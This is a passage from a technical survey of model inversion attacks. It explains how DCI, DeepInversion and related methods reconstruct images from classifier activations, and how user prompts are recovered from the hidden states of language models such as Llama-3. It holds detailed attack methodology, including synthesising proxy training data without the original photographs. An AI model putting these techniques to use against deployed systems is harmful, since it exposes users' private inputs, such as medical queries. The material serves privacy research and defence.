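| 16 | Token basis selection | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 4% | 56 |

The steep fall in exact recovery with depth is poor evidence that the deep layers have lost the prompt. At layer 8, changing only the method raises exact recovery from 6 to 48 per cent, and F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. Dong, Meng and colleagues suspect that the search at layer 16 stalls earlier. SIPIT, with the same kind of access, lost no accuracy on GPT-2 Small. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it agrees with the theorem that the information remains, even though some searches fail to find it.

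An inexact reconstruction can still reveal nearly all of the input. Token basis selection recovered a medical query of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 87. A typical mistake in another prompt was "boyfriend" instead of "friend"; the embedding of "friend" was only the third closest to the recovered one. The attack recovered up to 64 per cent of long programming prompts exactly from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder.

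An attacker without the weights can train a separate network to translate hidden states into text. Dong, Meng and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and exactly recovered 61 per cent of short prompts when the training text resembled them. A version trained on general conversations worked well on long mental-health queries but produced nothing meaningful for programming prompts. Like the image decoders, this method depends on suitable training data, though an attacker may be able to get text from the model itself.

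## Making proxy training data from the network itself

Training an inversion model requires inputs paired with their activations. The target network computes activations for any input, so only the inputs are missing. The easiest substitute to generate is an image of random pixels, with each of its 150,528 values drawn independently. Dong and colleagues reject these images as proxies because they are too different from real ones, although random draws could in principle produce any photograph.

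Random pixels and photographs already produce different activations in the first convolution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform random pixels have a standard deviation of 0.29. A filter that averages nine neighbouring pixels reduces this to 0.10, because the high and low values cancel. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the average varies almost as much as a single pixel. A filter that subtracts one pixel from the next has an output with a standard deviation of 0.41 on random pixels, but only 0.09 on a photograph with the same overall spread and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. Later layers combine these outputs, so an inversion module trained on random pixels would learn mostly from activations that photographs rarely produce.

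Quantisation, a related task, stores a network's weights and activations with fewer bits, and engineers need sample inputs to find the range that the activations cover. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, quantised DeiT-Base, an ImageNet classifier with 82 per cent accuracy, to 8 bits. Accuracy fell to 15 per cent with Gaussian noise as the sample inputs, but only to 79 per cent with images synthesised from the classifier itself. Noise might do less damage when the task is to recover a layer's input, but the test shows that activations from noise can be a very poor guide to activations from photographs.

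### From noise to synthetic photographs

DCI gets its proxies from DeepInversion. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced that method for distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one (the teacher), normally on real photographs. Yin and Molchanov, who both later worked on DCI, wanted to train the student without real photographs.

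DeepInversion keeps the target network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of a batch of images, which start as Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It passes the batch through the network and, at each batch-normalisation layer, computes the mean and variance of every channel over all images and positions. It compares these with the mean and variance that the layer has stored from training. It then calculates how each pixel should change to reduce the difference, takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the altered images.

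In the 2021 version of DCI, the full objective for a batch $\hat{x}$ is

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) + \sum_l \big\|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l\big\|_2 + \sum_l \big\|\sigma^2_l(\hat{x}) - \sigma^2_l\big\|_2 + \lambda\, R(\hat{x}).$$

The two sums penalize differences between the synthetic batch's statistics and the stored ones. In layer $l$, the vectors $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma^2_l(\hat{x})$ contain the channel means and variances for the synthetic batch, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ contain the stored values. If the layer has 48 channels, each norm is the length of a vector of 48 differences. The last term, $R$, is a smoothness penalty, such as the total variation that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

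The first term is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and a randomly assigned label $\hat{y}$, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. If an image is labelled "parrot", the penalty is 4.6 when the network gives parrots a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 when it gives them 0.9. Minimizing this penalty pushes each image towards its assigned class. The 2022 version of DCI omits the term, so only the statistics and the smoothness penalty shape the images. The proxies don't need to belong to known classes because the inversion model never uses the labels.

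Statistics are matched across a batch of images because the stored values describe the whole training set. A single photograph of a parrot may be much greener than the average training image, but a large, varied batch should be close to the average. Yin and colleagues synthesised ImageNet-sized images in batches of 1,216, with 20,000 updates per batch.

They also measured how much each term contributes, using CIFAR-10. The teacher, an 11-layer classifier, had an accuracy of 92.3 per cent, and chance is 10 per cent. A student with the same architecture reached 13.6 per cent when trained on images optimised from noise with the cross-entropy term alone. Adding penalties on roughness and extreme pixel values raised this to 36.6 per cent, and adding the statistics-matching term raised it to 84.2 per cent. The teacher correctly classified even the images optimised with cross-entropy alone, so a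 high class score does not show that an image is useful for training.

### One channel in numbers

Suppose one channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 0.20, and the synthetic batch gives it only four values: 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.3 and their variance is 0.05. With a single channel, the norms are just absolute differences, so the penalty is

$$|0.3 - 0.5| + |0.05 - 0.20| = 0.35.$$

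The mean is too low and the values are too close together. Raising any one value by a small amount raises the mean by a quarter of that amount. The effect on the variance depends on which value moves, because raising a value above the mean spreads the values out and raising one below the mean draws them in. For a value $z_i$ in a batch with mean $m$, the derivative of the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{4} - \frac{2}{4}(z_i - m),$$

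or −0.10, −0.20, −0.30 and −0.40 for the four values. Gradient descent moves each value against its derivative. With a step size of 0.5, the values become 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. All four have risen, and the largest has risen most. The mean is now 0.425, the variance is 0.078, and the penalty has fallen from 0.35 to about 0.20. If the values eventually reach −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, both statistics match and the penalty is zero.

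In a real network the optimisation can change these values only by changing pixels. Each pixel affects many channels in every later layer, so a change that corrects one channel may disturb others. This is one reason synthesis needs thousands of updates.

### What the statistics leave open

The values −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.20. So do two values of 0.053 and two of 0.947, although the first set is evenly spread and the second forms two clusters. If photographs made this channel switch between "off" and "on", a batch with evenly spread values would still get a perfect score.

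Yin and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so its mean and variance are enough to specify it. But the assumption applies to each channel separately, so it does not specify how channels vary together. Suppose one channel responds to green and another to feathers, and each is 1 for half of the images and 0 for the rest. Their means and variances are the same whether green and feathers always occur together, never do, or are unrelated.

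Matching many layers at once removes some of this freedom. If a filter in the next layer adds the two channels, its output has a variance of 1 when they always occur together, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 0 when they never occur together. The variance stored for that output rules out the wrong combinations. This helps only with combinations that some filter computes, so properties of photographs that the classifier ignores remain largely unconstrained.

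Dong and colleagues make a more formal claim. They write that matching the statistics is equivalent to reducing an integral probability metric between the synthetic and real images, and conclude that the two distributions are close. An integral probability metric compares distributions $P$ and $Q$ through a set $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions and reports the largest difference between their averages:

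$$d(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_P f(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q f(x) \,\big|.$$

The strength of the metric depends on $\mathcal{F}$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of a layer's channel activations, averaged over positions, and let the test functions be all weighted sums $a \cdot \phi(x)$ with $\|a\|_2 \leq 1$. The largest difference is then

$$\sup_{\|a\|_2 \leq 1} \big|\, a \cdot (\mathbb{E}_P \phi - \mathbb{E}_Q \phi) \,\big| = \big\|\mathbb{E}_P \phi - \mathbb{E}_Q \phi\big\|_2,$$

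which is the term for the means in DeepInversion's objective. Once the means agree, a difference in variances is the same as a difference in the averages of the squared activations, so test functions built from squares cover the other term. The claimed equivalence therefore holds for these functions. A distance of zero guarantees that the two distributions agree on these particular averages, but they can still differ in every other respect.

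There are also far fewer constraints than pixel values. ResNet-50, a common classifier that Yin and colleagues inverted, has 26,560 normalised channels and so stores 53,120 means and variances, while a batch of 1,216 images contains about 183 million pixel values. Many very different batches must fit the statistics equally well, and the smoothness penalty and random starting point help determine which one the optimisation finds.

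Yin and colleagues describe the batch-normalisation layers as storing "the history of previously seen data". The 53,120 statistics in these layers are about a third as many numbers as a single photograph contains. That is too few to identify a typical training image, but they indicate how strongly each learned pattern occurs across the training set. DeepInversion's images look realistic largely because of these statistics.

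Yin and colleagues found some of the expected gaps in the synthetic images. Important parts of the object, such as a bear's head or a bird's plumage, came out in detail, but backgrounds were mostly simplified to green for grass or blue for ocean. They also noticed that colours and backgrounds were similar across images. They suggest that the classifier may have kept only what it needs to tell the classes apart, or that starting every pixel from the same Gaussian distribution may limit variety. Simple backgrounds matter little for training a student that only has to name the object, but DCI also has to recover the background, so its inversion modules have less varied training data for a large part of most photographs.

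Yin and colleagues partly addressed the lack of variety with a second method, Adaptive DeepInversion. It trains a student during synthesis and adds a penalty that is high when student and teacher give similar predictions,

$$1 - \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The optimisation therefore looks for images that the student has not yet learned to classify. On CIFAR-10 this raised the student's accuracy from 84.2 to 90.8 per cent, so the images from plain DeepInversion had left out something useful. DCI's objective does not include this penalty.

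### Synthetic images against real ones

Matching the statistics doesn't guarantee that the two distributions are close, so the images have to be tested. Yin and colleagues first synthesised labelled images from ResNet-50 and passed them to four networks that had played no part in the synthesis. These networks gave the intended label to between 80 and 94 per cent of the images, compared with between 7 and 28 per cent of images made without matching the statistics. The objects in DeepInversion's images are therefore not just quirks of one network, though an image needs much less than realistic detail to be labelled correctly.

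They also trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch to imitate a teacher with 77.3 per cent accuracy. Each student in the table trained for 90 passes through its images.

| Source of the images | Number of images | Student's accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| Photographs from another collection, MS COCO | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
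| BigGAN, a pretrained image generator | 215,000 | 64.0% |

Students trained on DeepInversion's images did better than those trained on images from the generator, which had learned from real photographs, but worse than those trained on ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection. With 250 passes and a technique that blends pairs of images, the DeepInversion student reached 73.8 per cent, which Yin and colleagues emphasise is only 3.5 points below the teacher. The students trained on photographs did not get this extra training, so the result doesn't show that the gap between synthetic and real images had narrowed.

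The gap between real and synthetic images was larger when more of the network had been removed. Yin and colleagues removed half of the filters from ResNet-50 and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered to 69.8 per cent with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 66.0 per cent with MS COCO and 55.9 per cent with images from DeepInversion. When they removed only a fifth of the filters, the figures were 74.9, 73.8 and 72.0 per cent.

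These results concern classification. For inversion, the most direct evidence comes from the 2022 version of DCI. Dong and colleagues compared training the inversion model on synthetic images with training it on real ones, measuring the LPIPS distance (lower means more similar) between the recovered and original images.

| Training images | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.481 | 0.462 |
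| 10,000 | 0.443 | 0.430 |

Real images gave better results than synthetic ones, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap was only 0.019 with 1,000 images and 0.013 with 10,000. Increasing the number of synthetic images from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the distance by 0.038, so the number of images mattered more than whether they were real, and 10,000 synthetic images worked better than 1,000 real ones. Using more than 10,000 brought little further improvement. The 2021 version used 5,000 synthetic images and the 2022 version used 10,000.

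The gap may be so much smaller here than in distillation because inverting a convolution is a local task. An inversion module has to learn which small patch of input produced a small patch of activations. It uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so each image provides 196 overlapping examples on a 14 by 14 grid of positions, and 12,544 on a 112 by 112 grid. A student classifier gets only one example per image from which to learn what distinguishes a thousand classes. Edges, textures and patches of colour may also be enough for much of the inversion task, even if the whole scene is unconvincing.

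The comparison uses LPIPS, the measure most likely to benefit from DCI's cycle-consistency loss, so it may miss differences in colour or fine detail that a pixel measure would catch. The average gap is small, but it may be larger for some kinds of photograph. If synthetic backgrounds are simpler than real ones, for example, most of the extra error may be in images with complicated backgrounds. Still, replacing the proxies with the same number of real photographs removed only a small part of the error, so a lack of photographs is not the main reason DCI's recovered images are imperfect.

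### The cost of synthesis

DeepInversion is slow because every update requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. According to Yin and colleagues, synthesizing 215,000 images at 224 by 224 pixels from ResNet-50 took 2,800 hours on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, or 22 hours on 128 of them. This is about 47 seconds per image on one GPU, and the total grows in proportion to the number of images.

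Starting at a lower resolution reduced the time by a factor of 10.7. The procedure makes 2,000 updates to an image of 112 by 112 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and makes another 1,000 updates. The early updates, which settle the overall layout, process a quarter as many pixels. Generating 215,000 images this way takes 260 hours, or a little over 4 seconds per image.

At these rates, generating the 10,000 proxies for DCI would take about 130 processor hours with the original procedure and 12 with the faster one. A synthetic set as large as ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would take about 17,000 and 1,600 hours, respectively. Dong and colleagues point out that earlier trained inverters usually needed the whole training set of more than a million images, so combining them with DeepInversion would be impractical. A method that needs only a few thousand images requires modest computation,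 which an attacker performs once per target network rather than once per stolen photograph.

### Networks without batch normalisation

DeepInversion can't use a network whose developers have merged batch normalisation into the convolutions. One such network is RepVGG-A0, DCI's main test case, which has several parallel branches during training that its developers then fold into a single chain of convolutions. Dong and colleagues inverted the folded chain, so the batch normalisation statistics presumably came from the version used in training.

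Vision transformers don't usually store these statistics. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and combines information across the vectors through a mechanism called attention. It usually rescales each vector by that vector's own mean and variance, which it computes afresh for every input, so it doesn't need stored averages over the training data.

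*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the statistics with random changes to the image during synthesis. It starts with a class label and searches for an image that scores highly for that class. The optimisation begins with a small patch, then repeatedly enlarges it and surrounds it with new noise, in seven stages of 400 updates. This keeps the object near the centre. Otherwise, parts of it tend to drift to the edges, because the network responds in much the same way wherever they appear.

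At every update, the method also shifts the image slightly and changes its colours. The colour change, ColorShift, turns each colour channel $x$ into

$$\sigma x - \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ is a random factor between 0.37 and 2.72. Where memory allows, the method averages the class score over as many as 32 recoloured copies. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this prevents the optimisation from getting a high score through colour and texture alone, so it has to produce recognisable shapes.

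They tested the method by passing one synthetic image per class to various other classifiers. When the images were made from a vision transformer, the other classifiers recognised the intended class 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 35 per cent for images made with only penalties on roughness and large pixel values. For ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, the new method did slightly worse, with 49 per cent against 51.

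These images have deliberately unnatural colours, which would be a defect in proxies for DCI because an inversion model has to recover colours. On convolutional networks, Ghiasi and colleagues obtained natural colours by running DeepInversion on the finished images, but that again requires stored statistics.

Later work on vision transformers has concentrated on speed. Hu and colleagues dropped the statistics term from DeepInversion and kept the class and smoothness penalties. They found that optimising the patches containing the object reduced the class penalty from 10.78 to 0.12, while optimising the background patches reduced it only to 10.69. Their method therefore uses the network's attention weights to find the patches that matter least to the prediction and deletes them. It removes 30 per cent of the remaining patches after 50, 100, 200 and 300 of the 4,000 updates. This leaves about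 47 of the 196 patches and makes synthesis from DeiT-Base 3.8 times as fast.

Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, dispute the idea that the deleted patches are useless. They trained students on synthetic images that kept only the patches with the highest attention, those with the lowest, a random selection or the top of the image. All the students reached between 92.5 and 92.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With enough updates, recognisable parts of the object appeared in whichever patches remained.

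Their own method uses this to make several images in one run. At set points it removes the patches with the highest attention, saves them as a finished image and continues to optimise the others, which then develop new features. It is up to ten times as fast as optimising whole images and twice as fast as the method of Hu and colleagues. Without such shortcuts, making 128 images from DeiT-Base takes about an hour on one graphics processor, or 28 seconds per image.

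The two groups also disagree about whether deleting patches affects quality. When Hu and colleagues quantised DeiT-Base with 4-bit weights, deleting three quarters of the patches raised accuracy from 76.0 to 77.5 per cent. In the same kind of test, Heo and Choi found a slight fall, from 80.2 to 79.9 per cent. Their results with complete images differ by about four points, more than the effect of deleting patches in either study, so other details of the set-up must matter more. The disagreement matters little for DCI, because an inversion model could learn little about backgrounds or how neighbouring regions fit together from an image with three quarters of its area missing.

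### Statistics saved from real data

Researchers can also supply the statistics that a transformer lacks. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The goal is for CLIP to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, so it trains on synthetic images of the old classes after the real photographs are gone. While the photographs are still available, the researchers save the mean and standard deviation of each layer's inputs.

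Their synthesis works backwards through the model one layer at a time. It starts with a target for the final activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real photographs of the class. It then optimises an input to the last layer that produces this target, uses that input as the target for the layer before and continues to the pixels. At each layer, the objective is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\hat{\mu}, \hat{\sigma}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma)\big) + \text{mean squared error},$$

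where the error is the difference between the layer's output and its target. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussian distributions, one with the synthetic batch's mean and standard deviation and the other with the saved ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \frac{\sigma}{\hat{\sigma}} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2 + (\hat{\mu} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

For the channel above, with a mean of 0.3 instead of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.20, this is 0.69 + 0.23 − 0.50, or about 0.42. Like DeepInversion's penalty, it depends only on the mean and variance, and it is zero only when both match.

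A single layer is easier to invert than the whole model, so the backward pass gives a good starting image. Images made with 200 updates per layer and 600 on the full model worked better than those made with 3,400 updates on the full model alone. DCI also divides the network into parts, but it trains a reusable inverse for each part, whereas Tong and colleagues optimise every new image separately.

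Because a mean and variance may miss important properties of the real activations, they train a small extra network on those activations and use it to choose a more varied set of targets. In their tests with CLIP, this changed accuracy by −0.15 to +1.05 percentage points. The extra information therefore helped a little, at least for keeping a model accurate on classes it learned earlier.

Tong and colleagues call their method data-free because the saved statistics are highly compressed and "contain no identifiable information about the original data". The method suits a developer who once had the photographs but may no longer keep them. An attacker who copies a published CLIP model could not use it, because the ordinary model file does not include these statistics and the attacker has no photographs from which to compute them. Zero-shot inversion of a transformer would need proxies made some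 other way.

Methods for transformers have been tested on whether their synthetic images help to visualise, compress or teach a classifier. None of them recovers a particular photograph from its activations. Images can work well for those purposes even if they have odd colours, lack backgrounds or resemble no individual training image. No one has yet tested whether they contain enough ordinary visual detail to train an inversion model.

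### Proxy data for text

A language model can produce its own proxy data much more easily than an image classifier can. Anyone who can run the model can sample text from it, and each sample is already a valid sequence of tokens without smoothness penalties or stored statistics. PTP, a 2026 method, trains an inverse model on sequences that the target model generated.

Text sampled from a model follows the distribution the model has learned to write, which may differ from what people type into it. The translator that Dong, Meng and colleagues trained on general conversations failed on programming prompts, so coverage matters for text too. An attacker can try to widen coverage by prompting the model for different kinds of text.

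Zero-shot embedding inversion, from 2025, starts with an embedding of a whole passage, a single vector that summarises the text, and uses a trained corrector to improve a draft reconstruction. PTP starts with the target model's outputs. Both methods show how to obtain training text without the original data, but neither uses the activations of inner layers, so they do not test the block-by-block inversion that DCI performs.

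## Training the inverse one block at a time

DCI trains the inversion model in pieces, using the proxy images and the activations that the target network computes for them. It divides the target network into blocks $F_1, F_2, \dots$, numbered from the input, and gives each block $F_k$ its own inversion module $G_k$, a small network that maps the block's output back to its input. Dong and colleagues start at the input and work towards the deeper blocks:

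1. Take the first block and train $G_1$ to turn its output back into the proxy image.
2. Move one block deeper, to block $k$. Run the proxy images through the target network to get the activations that enter and leave this block.
3. Train $G_k$ to turn the activations that leave the block into those that entered it.
4. Connect $G_k$ to the earlier modules and fine-tune all $k$ of them together, so that the whole chain recovers the image.
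5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chain reaches the chosen depth.

The finished modules run in the opposite order, deepest first. To invert three blocks, the activations go through $G_3$, then $G_2$, then $G_1$:

$$x' = G_1(G_2(G_3(F_3(F_2(F_1(x)))))).$$

The main text of the 2022 version prints the composition in reverse order, as $F_{1:k}^{-1} = F_k^{-1} \circ F_{1:(k-1)}^{-1}$, which would send deep activations into modules built for the first few blocks. The appendix gives the correct order.

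### Three losses

Each module trains on a sum of three losses. Let $u_k$ be the activations that enter block $k$ when the target network processes a proxy image $x$, so that $u_1 = x$. The block reconstruction loss compares them with the module's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \| u_k - G_k(F_k(u_k)) \|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the differences. This gives the module an exact target only one block away. However, it treats all errors in $u_k$ alike. If the earlier modules magnify errors in one channel tenfold and almost ignore errors in another, an error of 0.1 costs the same in both channels, although its effect on the final image is very different.

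The image reconstruction loss takes this into account by running the whole chain and comparing pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = \| x - x' \|_1, \qquad x' = G_1(G_2(\cdots G_k(F_k(u_k)) \cdots)).$$

For the first block, the image loss and the block loss are identical. For later blocks, the image loss also includes errors that build up along the chain. The image loss handles texture poorly. Suppose part of the original image has vertical stripes, with pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 in alternate columns, and the activations reveal the stripes but not which columns are dark. Plain grey, at 0.5, has an error of 0.3 at every pixel. A guess at the stripes has no error if it is right and an error of 0.6 at every pixel if it is one column off, so its average error is also 0.3. The image loss is therefore no lower on average for stripes than for grey. The squared error that Dosovitskiy and Brox used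 would be lower for grey, at 0.09 against an average of 0.18 for stripes.

The cycle-consistency loss passes the recovered image through the target network again and compares its activations with those of the original at every depth:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \| F_{1:l}(x) - F_{1:l}(x') \|_1,$$

where $F_{1:l}$ stands for the first $l$ blocks. Suppose that one layer of the target network subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and applies ReLU, and that the next layer averages neighbouring pairs of the results. The averages are 0.3 for the stripes in either position and 0 for plain grey, so the cycle-consistency loss favours stripes. The recovered image then has the right texture, but half of the time its stripes are in the wrong columns.

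Matching activations would not be enough on its own, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's strange images showed. Comparing pixels during training makes the inversion model less likely to produce such images.

The full loss for block $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}.$$

The 2022 version prints the sum without $\alpha$, while the 2021 version sets $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$. The cycle-consistency loss still matters at this weight because it adds up differences over many activations (the first convolution of RepVGG-A0 alone outputs 602,112 numbers). A raw total of a million contributes 0.1 after weighting. Dong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to make this term about the same size as the others.

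Fine-tuning uses the same loss, so its block term applies only to the newest module. The earlier modules can become less accurate inverses of their own blocks if this improves the final image. To invert a network from several depths, it is therefore better to save a copy of the chain at each depth.

### How errors accumulate

No module inverts its block perfectly, and each one passes its errors on to the next. Suppose that every module adds an error of $b$ and multiplies the error it receives by $a$. After $n$ modules, the total is

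$$b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}) = b\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}.$$

As an illustration, with $b = 0.01$ and $a = 1.1$, the error after 21 blocks is about 0.64. Without amplification ($a = 1$), it is 0.21, and if each module instead reduced the incoming error by a tenth, it would be 0.09. Removing amplification therefore helps more than halving the error each module adds, which would reduce the 0.64 to 0.32. The deepest modules contribute most to the final error because their errors pass through the most other modules. With $a = 1.1$, the deepest seven of the 21 modules cause more than half of the final error.

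Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, encountered error amplification in ViT, a vision transformer. ViT first applies a linear map that turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which contains 768 numbers, into a vector of 768 numbers. This map has an exact inverse, but it is ill-conditioned, so small errors in the recovered vectors caused large errors in the pixels. They replaced the exact inverse with a small trained network. An approximate inverse can therefore work better in a chain than an exact one if it is less sensitive to errors in its input.

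Errors also grow because a block's inputs in the finished chain can differ from those it was trained on. For example, $G_5$ is trained on the target network's true activations but then receives the output of $G_6$, which may be blurred or slightly wrong in ways that never occurred during training.

Dong and colleagues added joint fine-tuning because they observed that errors increased with depth when they trained the modules one after another. During fine-tuning, every module except the deepest receives the imperfect output of the previous module and can learn to correct for its typical errors, but it cannot restore information that the target network has discarded.

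### Choosing the blocks

RepVGG-A0 has the finest division, with one module for each convolution and its batch normalisation and ReLU. Each module has a similar structure to its block, but with the input and output sizes swapped. For example, the second convolution reduces 48 channels from 112 by 112 to 56 by 56, so its module outputs four times as many numbers as it receives.

ResNet-18 can't be divided this finely. It consists mainly of residual blocks, each with two convolutions and a shortcut that adds the block's input to the result. Leaving out the final ReLU, a residual block computes

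$$y = u + h(u),$$

where $h$ stands for the two convolutions. Undoing the second convolution would require $h(u)$ on its own, but subtracting $u$ from $y$ to get it requires the very input that the module is supposed to recover. Dong and colleagues therefore train one module for each residual block. They also treat the first four layers (convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling) as one unit. Because this unit begins at the image, its module is trained to recover pixels and doesn't have to reproduce the values that max pooling discarded.

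ResNet-50 is divided into only five sub-networks. The first is the same kind of initial unit as in ResNet-18, and the others contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 residual blocks. Each block has three convolutions, so the largest sub-network has 18. Inverting these sub-networks is much closer to training a few medium-sized decoders than to inverting a network layer by layer.

With larger blocks, errors accumulate over fewer steps from one module to the next, but each module has a harder task. Dong and colleagues did not compare different ways of dividing the same network, so it is unclear which block size works best.

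### The training schedule

In the 2021 version, each new module trains for 3,000 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and the chain then fine-tunes for another 3,000 steps at $10^{-4}$. The learning rate controls how far each step changes the weights, so the lower rate makes smaller changes to modules that already work. The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

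The learning rate also falls within each stage, by a rule called cosine annealing. If it starts at $\eta_0$ and should fall to zero over $T$ steps, then after $t$ steps it is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The learning rate starts close to $\eta_0$, falls to half that value midway and is almost zero at the end. Dong and colleagues use three warm restarts, which return the rate to a high value while keeping the weights learned so far.

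The first module has nothing to connect to, so it needs no fine-tuning. Reaching layer 21 of RepVGG-A0 thus takes 21 rounds of module training and 20 of fine-tuning:

$$21 \times 3{,}000 + 20 \times 3{,}000 = 123{,}000 \text{ updates}.$$

The same calculation gives much smaller totals for the ResNets.

| Target network and depth | Modules | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| RepVGG-A0, 21 convolutions | 21 | 123,000 |
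| ResNet-18, 15 convolutions | 8 | 45,000 |
| ResNet-50, all five sub-networks | 5 | 27,000 |

Some updates take more work than others, because fine-tuning changes every module in the chain and the chain keeps growing. For RepVGG-A0, the first module changes in 63,000 of the updates and the last in only 6,000. If one change to one module counts as one unit of work, module training takes 63,000 units and fine-tuning takes 690,000. Training all 21 modules together for the full 123,000 updates would take about 2.6 million. The gradual approach therefore takes less work per update, but most of that work is still joint training of the chain.

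### The case for working block by block

Dong and colleagues give two reasons for not training a decoder end to end. A single block is less complex and less nonlinear than the whole network, so it is easier to invert. Block-wise training also provides a target at every block, whereas an end-to-end decoder learns only from the difference between the original and recovered images. If a 21-block decoder produces a poor image, the pixel error only indirectly shows which part of the decoder caused the error.

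Both reasons are plausible, but neither was tested. The ablation studies in the 2022 version (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) vary only the kind and number of training images. Dong and colleagues report no runs without the cycle-consistency loss, the joint fine-tuning or the separate training of each module. The most useful missing comparison is with an end-to-end decoder that uses the same architecture, proxy images and image loss. Without it, it is unclear whether separate module training is essential or only a convenient way to find good starting weights for the joint training that follows.

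Dong and colleagues do have some evidence against adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recovered images from training images while the decoder learns to make them harder to distinguish. They retrained the adversarial method from Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up paper on synthetic images (5,000 in the 2021 version), and it performed much worse than DCI. In the 2022 version, they report the same result for GMI, another generative attack. They argue that adversarial training is unstable on synthetic data.

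Another reason to expect trouble is that the discriminator never receives a real photograph, so it pushes the decoder to imitate the proxies, including any unnatural colours and textures. Training the decoder only to reproduce its input does not add this pressure.

These comparisons support the claim that DCI works better than the other methods with a small synthetic training set. They don't show why, because the other methods use a discriminator and also lack DCI's block targets and cycle-consistency loss. Dong and colleagues credit the block targets and the loss, but much of the improvement might come from leaving out the discriminator.

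### Block-wise and end-to-end training on transformers

Rathjens and colleagues compared block-wise with end-to-end training, which Dong and colleagues did not, although they used different networks and real photographs. They inverted four transformer-based vision models by training a separate module for each stage to minimise the squared error in that stage's input. They then connected modules of the same design and trained them end to end on the pixel error alone. The block-wise version had no joint fine-tuning, and neither version had a cycle-consistency loss.

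The table shows the results for ViT, DeiT III (the same architecture trained differently) and Swin, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. To measure accuracy, Rathjens and colleagues passed the recovered images back through the target network and counted how often it classified them correctly.

| Activations from | PSNR, block-wise | PSNR, end-to-end | LPIPS, block-wise | LPIPS, end-to-end | Accuracy, block-wise | Accuracy, end-to-end |
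|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, stage 1 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 83% | 84% |
| Swin, stage 2 | 30.6 | 35.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 81% | 80% |
| Swin, stage 3 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 66% | 49% |
| Swin, stage 4 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 46% | 17% |
| ViT, encoder | 20.2 | 22.2 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 60% | 60% |
| DeiT III, encoder | 19.7 | 24.0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 67% | 67% |

End-to-end training gave equal or better PSNR everywhere, so low pixel error does not require training the blocks separately when real images are plentiful. But block-wise training preserved the subject much better in Swin's last two stages. The block-wise images were also closer to the originals when compared using CLIP, an independent model, so the advantage is not just a result of testing the images on Swin itself.

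The fourth model, DETR, finds and labels objects in a scene. It passes the image through a ResNet-50, then a transformer encoder, a decoder and a prediction head. Here too, the end-to-end images had lower pixel errors, and the block-wise ones had clearer content. From the decoder stage onwards, the block-wise images contained recognisable objects but had a higher pixel error than the dataset's average image, which is a uniform greyish one.

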